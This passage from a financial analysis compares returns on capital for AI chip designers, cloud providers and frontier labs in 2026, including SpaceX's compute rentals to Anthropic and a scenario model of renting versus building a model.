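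More recent inquiries have focused on the clouds themselves. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in British cloud services, with 30–40% of customer spending, and that the cost of moving data and software kept customers from switching. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether those two companies' clouds should face the stricter rules it applies to the largest digital platforms. Both authorities left out Google's cloud because it is much smaller, even though Google is the only one of the three with its own frontier model.

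## Which strategy has earned more so far?

Companies that sell compute have earned far more than companies that build models, but most of the money has gone to chip designers. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion in its latest quarter. CoreWeave and SpaceX's AI business, which both rent out Nvidia chips, made about $0.6 billion between them. Anthropic and OpenAI lost money.

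These businesses need very different amounts of capital. A chip designer owns little equipment, a cloud provider has to buy a lot of it before it can collect rent, and a lab can rent nearly everything. So we can't judge from their profit margins which of them makes the best use of investors' money.

### Profit per dollar of capital

The usual measure for that is return on invested capital:

ROIC = operating profit × (1 − t) / K

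- t is the tax rate.
- K is invested capital, the money that shareholders and lenders have put into the business, minus spare cash.

Suppose a lab makes $5 of operating profit on $100 of annual revenue and needs $10 of capital. Its pre-tax return on capital is 50% a year. A cloud provider that makes $20 on the same revenue but needs $300 of capital has a return of less than 7%, even though its margin is four times as high.

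Two suppliers can also charge the same rent and earn very different returns. If a gigawatt rents for $11 billion a year, costs $3.1 billion a year to run and uses equipment that lasts five years, a supplier that pays $35 billion for Nvidia systems makes $0.9 billion a year before tax. That is a margin of 8% and, after 21% tax, an annual return of 2% on the purchase price. If Google's TPUs cost the $18.4 billion estimated earlier, it makes $4.2 billion a year before tax, a margin of 38% and an after-tax return of 18%.

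The value a business creates each year depends on its size as well as its rate of return. It is roughly (ROIC − c) × K, where c is the cost of capital and K is the capital invested. If c is 8%, a business that earns 40% on $5 billion creates $1.6 billion a year, and one that earns 12% on $100 billion creates $4 billion. But if investors require 16% from the larger business because of its risk, it destroys $4 billion of value a year.

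### The results, company by company

The figures below are for July to September 2026, except that Nvidia's quarter ended in October and the Broadcom and Oracle figures are older and cover each company as a whole. A dash means there is no usable public figure.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit (margin) | Capital spending | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8bn | $77.5bn (67%) | Small, since TSMC owns the factories | $390bn of supply commitments |
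| Broadcom, year to November 2025 | $63.9bn | $25.5bn (40%) | $0.6bn | The later TPU leases and backstop |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | $11.1bn (36%) | – | The cost of developing Gemini; gains on shares in labs |
| Oracle, September–November 2025 | $16.1bn | $4.7bn (29%) | $12bn | OpenAI's largest payments, which start in 2027 |
| CoreWeave | $3.7bn | $0.2bn (6%) | $37–39bn forecast for 2026 | $0.8bn of interest |
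| SpaceX's AI segment | $7.6bn | $0.4bn (6%) | $16.4bn | Interest; the $60bn price of Cursor |
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn (−3%) | $0.5bn in January–June | Equipment its suppliers buy; future commitments |
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | −$13.5bn (−135%) | – | Equipment its suppliers buy; future commitments |

Nvidia's position is the strongest by almost any measure. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, while CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's machines, had to borrow.

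Nvidia's margin may be near its peak, though. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter as $130 billion of revenue at a gross margin of 71–72%, down from 74.8%. Gross profit would rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion, but the next quarter has an extra week, so gross profit per week would stay at roughly $6.6 billion.

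Nvidia also carries more risk than its low capital spending suggests. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, equal to nine months of revenue at the forecast rate. If customers stopped ordering, Nvidia would still owe much of that money to its suppliers.

Broadcom's annual accounts put its gross margin at about 68%, not far below Nvidia's. Its operating margin, about 40%, is much lower than Nvidia's, partly because Broadcom is still writing off the cost of companies it bought, such as VMware. Software brought in about two fifths of Broadcom's revenue that year, so its overall operating margin is a poor guide to what it earns on TPUs. In December 2025 Broadcom warned that a larger share of AI sales would lower its gross margin.

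Oracle's 29% is an even worse guide to renting out accelerators, because cloud infrastructure made up only about one-fourth of its revenue that quarter and its older software business is very profitable.

CoreWeave currently earns far less on its capital than that capital costs. Its latest operating profit comes to about $0.8 billion a year, which is less than 2% of its debt, and it pays about 7% interest on that debt. Including shareholders' money would make the return even lower. The return should improve as new sites open.

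Google Cloud very probably earns an after-tax return of more than 8% on its capital, although Alphabet doesn't publish how much capital the cloud uses. At its third-quarter rate, Google Cloud makes $44.5 billion a year in profit, or about $35 billion after 21% tax. Its return would be below 8% only if it used more than $440 billion of capital. Alphabet's capital spending across all its businesses was about $90 billion in 2025, though it has spent much more since.

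### Where Alphabet puts the cost of Gemini

Ontiveros and colleagues argue that Google Cloud's rising margin is an illusion, because the cloud sells access to Gemini without paying to train it. In its filings, Alphabet does report shared AI research, including the development of general models, outside the cloud segment, under "Alphabet-level activities". Alphabet-level activities cost $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier.

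If Google Cloud had borne that $5.4 billion cost in the third quarter, its operating profit would have fallen to $5.7 billion and its margin from 36% to 19%. Charging Cloud the full amount overstates its share, because Search, YouTube and the Gemini app use the same models, and the $5.4 billion includes some costs unrelated to AI. If Cloud bore half, its margin would be 27%. But Alphabet's research costs have probably risen since March, so the third-quarter total may have been higher than $5.4 billion.

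The cloud would be profitable even if it were charged the whole bill, so "illusion" is too strong. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that AI provided 36% of Google Cloud's revenue in the first quarter and that more than 80% of this came from renting out infrastructure. Selling access to models therefore brought in at most about 7% of the cloud's revenue, though at higher margins than the rest.

The missing research costs make it unfair to compare Google Cloud's margin with a lab's. Before research costs, Anthropic's margin in the first half of the year was 55%, compared with Google Cloud's 36%.

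### SpaceX adds a rental business

SpaceX comes closest to a test of both strategies at one company. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, which develops the Grok models. By then xAI had built large data centres in Memphis, called Colossus and Colossus II, to train its own models.

According to Tunguz, SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes the social network X, lost about $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, an operating margin of −199%. It also had $12.7 billion of capital spending.

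SpaceX agreed to its first large rental in May, a contract with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to listing documents quoted in Willison (2026). SpaceX would continue training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites it was renting out.

| Period | Segment revenue | Operating result | Capital spending | Anthropic's payments (estimated) |
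|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn | $12.7bn | None |
| January–March 2026 | – | −$2.5bn | – | None |
| April–June 2026 | $2.6bn | −$1.3bn | – | $1.5bn |
| July–September 2026 | $7.6bn | $0.4bn | $16.4bn | $5.0bn |

The first-quarter loss comes from Fortune (2026). The last column uses figures for an unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that this customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that identifies Customer B as Anthropic. Its share rose to 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion.

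Anthropic says it spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter. The match could be a coincidence, but a contract with a 90-day exit fits the description of short-term compute well. If SpaceX received nearly all of that money, Anthropic's most expensive compute came from a competitor that had bought the machines for its own models.

The rent leaves about $4.9 billion of Anthropic's compute bill for all its other suppliers. Anthropic's compute payments could therefore have made up at most 11% of AWS's revenue or 16% of Google Cloud's, down from the 13% or 20% calculated earlier using the original SpaceX rent.

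SpaceX also seems to have charged a high price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in June. If Anthropic had rented all of it, the third-quarter payments would come to $14.4 billion per gigawatt-year, about 30% more than CoreWeave's average. Anthropic presumably rented only part of that capacity, which would make the price even higher, but SpaceX has been adding capacity since then.

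### Leases, Grok and Cursor

SpaceX's AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, sells more than computing capacity. In the third quarter it added Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. SpaceX attributes the segment's growth mainly to cloud agreements, Cursor and wider use of Grok, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). But the filing divides the segment's revenue only into advertising ($538 million) and "solutions and infrastructure" ($7.02 billion).

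Subtracting Anthropic's $5.0 billion from the second figure leaves about $2.0 billion for Cursor, Grok, subscriptions and any other leases. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at about $4 billion and xAI's at $3.2–3.8 billion. If the xAI figure includes X's advertising, as its size suggests, a rough split looks like this:

| Source of revenue, July–September 2026 | Amount | Basis |
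|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rent | $5.0bn | Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue |
| Cursor | Up to $1.0bn | Sacra's estimate, if SpaceX counted the whole quarter |
| Grok and subscriptions | $0.3–0.4bn | Sacra's estimate minus advertising |
| Google's rent and everything else | At least $0.6–0.7bn | What remains |
| Advertising | $0.5bn | Filing |

At $920 million a month, Google would have paid about $2.8 billion over a full quarter, more than the whole $2.0 billion. So either Google's contract had barely begun, or Google was still paying a reduced rate.

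Without Anthropic's $5.0 billion of rent, and with the same costs, the segment would have lost about $4.6 billion in the quarter instead of earning $431 million. The leases alone probably earned much more than $431 million, because the segment's costs also include training Grok. SpaceX doesn't publish how much that training cost.

Renting has clearly improved SpaceX's results. Anthropic's rent in one quarter was larger than the whole segment's revenue in 2025. It is less clear that SpaceX earns a good return. Its third-quarter profit, annualized, is $1.7 billion before tax, or about 6% of the segment's combined capital spending in 2025 and the latest quarter. Adding the $60 billion for Cursor brings the return below 2%. These percentages may be too low because much of the new equipment wasn't producing revenue yet, but they may also be too high because they leave out capital spending in the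 first half of 2026.

SpaceX is also investing faster than ever. Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, told analysts that the whole company's capital spending would rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to $35–40 billion in the fourth (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has grown. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to its IPO filing, as reported in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元* (杨, 2026). Anthropic can end parts of the agreement on 90 days' notice after January and March 2027. If it left as early as possible, SpaceX would collect at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of that maximum.

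As SpaceX spends more on capacity for customers, it has more to lose if Anthropic uses its option to leave. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has argued that the company is safer than neoclouds because it also has Starlink and rockets. He said lenders had almost stopped financing companies that rely on AI data centres alone. Starlink's segment made $2.4 billion of operating profit in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That would have covered only about half of the loss SpaceX's AI segment would have made without Anthropic.

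### Gains on shares in the labs

A supplier that owns part of a lab can profit even if the rent the lab pays for computing capacity barely covers the supplier's costs. If the supplier owns 14% of a lab whose value rises from $500 billion to $1 trillion, its shares gain $70 billion. It can report that gain as income without receiving any cash.

Alphabet reported $99 billion of gains on equity securities in the second quarter of 2026, almost nine times Google Cloud's third-quarter operating profit. In the third quarter, it reported a net loss of $8.7 billion on such securities. Google Cloud's profit and its 36% margin exclude these gains and losses.

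Anthropic accounts for only part of the second-quarter gain. Alphabet has also owned shares in SpaceX since 2015, and SpaceX went public in June. The third-quarter loss probably didn't come from Anthropic, whose convertible notes rose in value that quarter. A fall in SpaceX's share price could explain it.

Those notes account for most of the $104 billion net loss that MarketWatch reports for Anthropic's first nine months of 2026. Investors who own them could record gains where Anthropic recorded losses.

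Microsoft, by contrast, has to record its share of OpenAI's losses, so its stake can reduce its reported profit even while OpenAI's value is rising. Adding these reported gains and losses to cloud profits would therefore make Google and Microsoft look much less alike than they are.

Alphabet could still lose much of its gain. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion in its IPO. A 14% stake would be worth $210–280 billion at that valuation, and a 10% fall would reduce its value by $21–28 billion, or about two quarters of Google's cloud profit.

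It is also debatable how much of this gain is a return on supplying compute. SoftBank also gains when OpenAI's value rises, without renting it any accelerators. Google's gain is a return on supplying compute only to the extent that supplying Anthropic let Google buy shares at a lower price or made Anthropic more valuable. Both are plausible, because Anthropic needed capacity as well as money, but nobody can separate that part of the $99 billion from the rest. Through its shares, Google in effect earns part of the profit from frontier models it didn't build.

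### Three outcomes for one gigawatt

The results so far come from a period when nearly every machine was busy. A rough model can show how the two strategies compare if demand changes. All of these figures are assumptions for illustration:

- Google buys a gigawatt of TPUs for $18.4 billion. They last five years and are worth nothing at the end.
- Running costs are $3.1 billion a year, and investors require an 8% return.
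- If Google rents out the gigawatt, it gets $11 billion a year.
- If Google uses it to develop and sell its own model, researchers, sales staff and other expenses cost another $8 billion a year.

The model's revenue per gigawatt is the hardest number to choose. Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. If compute costs $11 billion per gigawatt, that implies revenue of about $19 billion per gigawatt. Ontiveros and colleagues were expecting about $42 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt in the second quarter. The strong-demand case uses $25 billion.

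In the second case, competition cuts the model's revenue by 40%, to $15 billion, while its costs stay the same. A tenant in that position might pay its rent in full or negotiate it down to $8 billion after two years.

In the third case, the model fails after a year. Google has earned nothing in that year if the model was its own, and if it was a tenant's, the tenant stops paying. Either way, the machines sit idle for six months before Google rents them to a new tenant, for $11 billion if other labs are still growing or $7 billion if the whole market has weakened.

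| Outcome | Profit from renting out | Profit from Google's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | $13.1bn | $37.1bn |
| Falling model prices, tenant pays in full | $13.1bn | −$2.8bn |
| Falling model prices, tenant gets a lower rent | $6.5bn | −$2.8bn |
| Failed model, other labs still growing | $8.4bn | −$9.2bn |
| Failed model, weak market | −$2.1bn | −$19.7bn |

These are five-year totals in today's money, after the 8% return. In the strong-demand case, building a model earns almost three times as much as renting, because a fixed rent doesn't rise with the tenant's success. In every other case, renting is better. If strong demand, falling prices with a lower rent, and a failed model in a growing market were equally likely, renting would earn $9.3 billion on average and building $8.4 billion.

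Google's own model would earn exactly as much as renting out the capacity if its revenue were $19 billion a year, the figure implied by Anthropic's third quarter. Above that, building earns more, and each extra $1 billion of yearly revenue is worth about $4 billion over the five years.

This simple model treats the gigawatt as a separate business. A good Gemini model also helps Search and Google's other products, which would favour building, but Google would have to keep buying more capacity for each new version. In the strong-demand case, renting to Anthropic would also give Google a share of Anthropic's profits.

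If strong demand and a failed model were the only possible outcomes, Google would need about a 42% chance of strong demand to prefer building. A new model is riskier than a signed lease, so investors might require a higher return from it. If they required 16% from the model and 8% from the lease, Google would need about a 60% chance.
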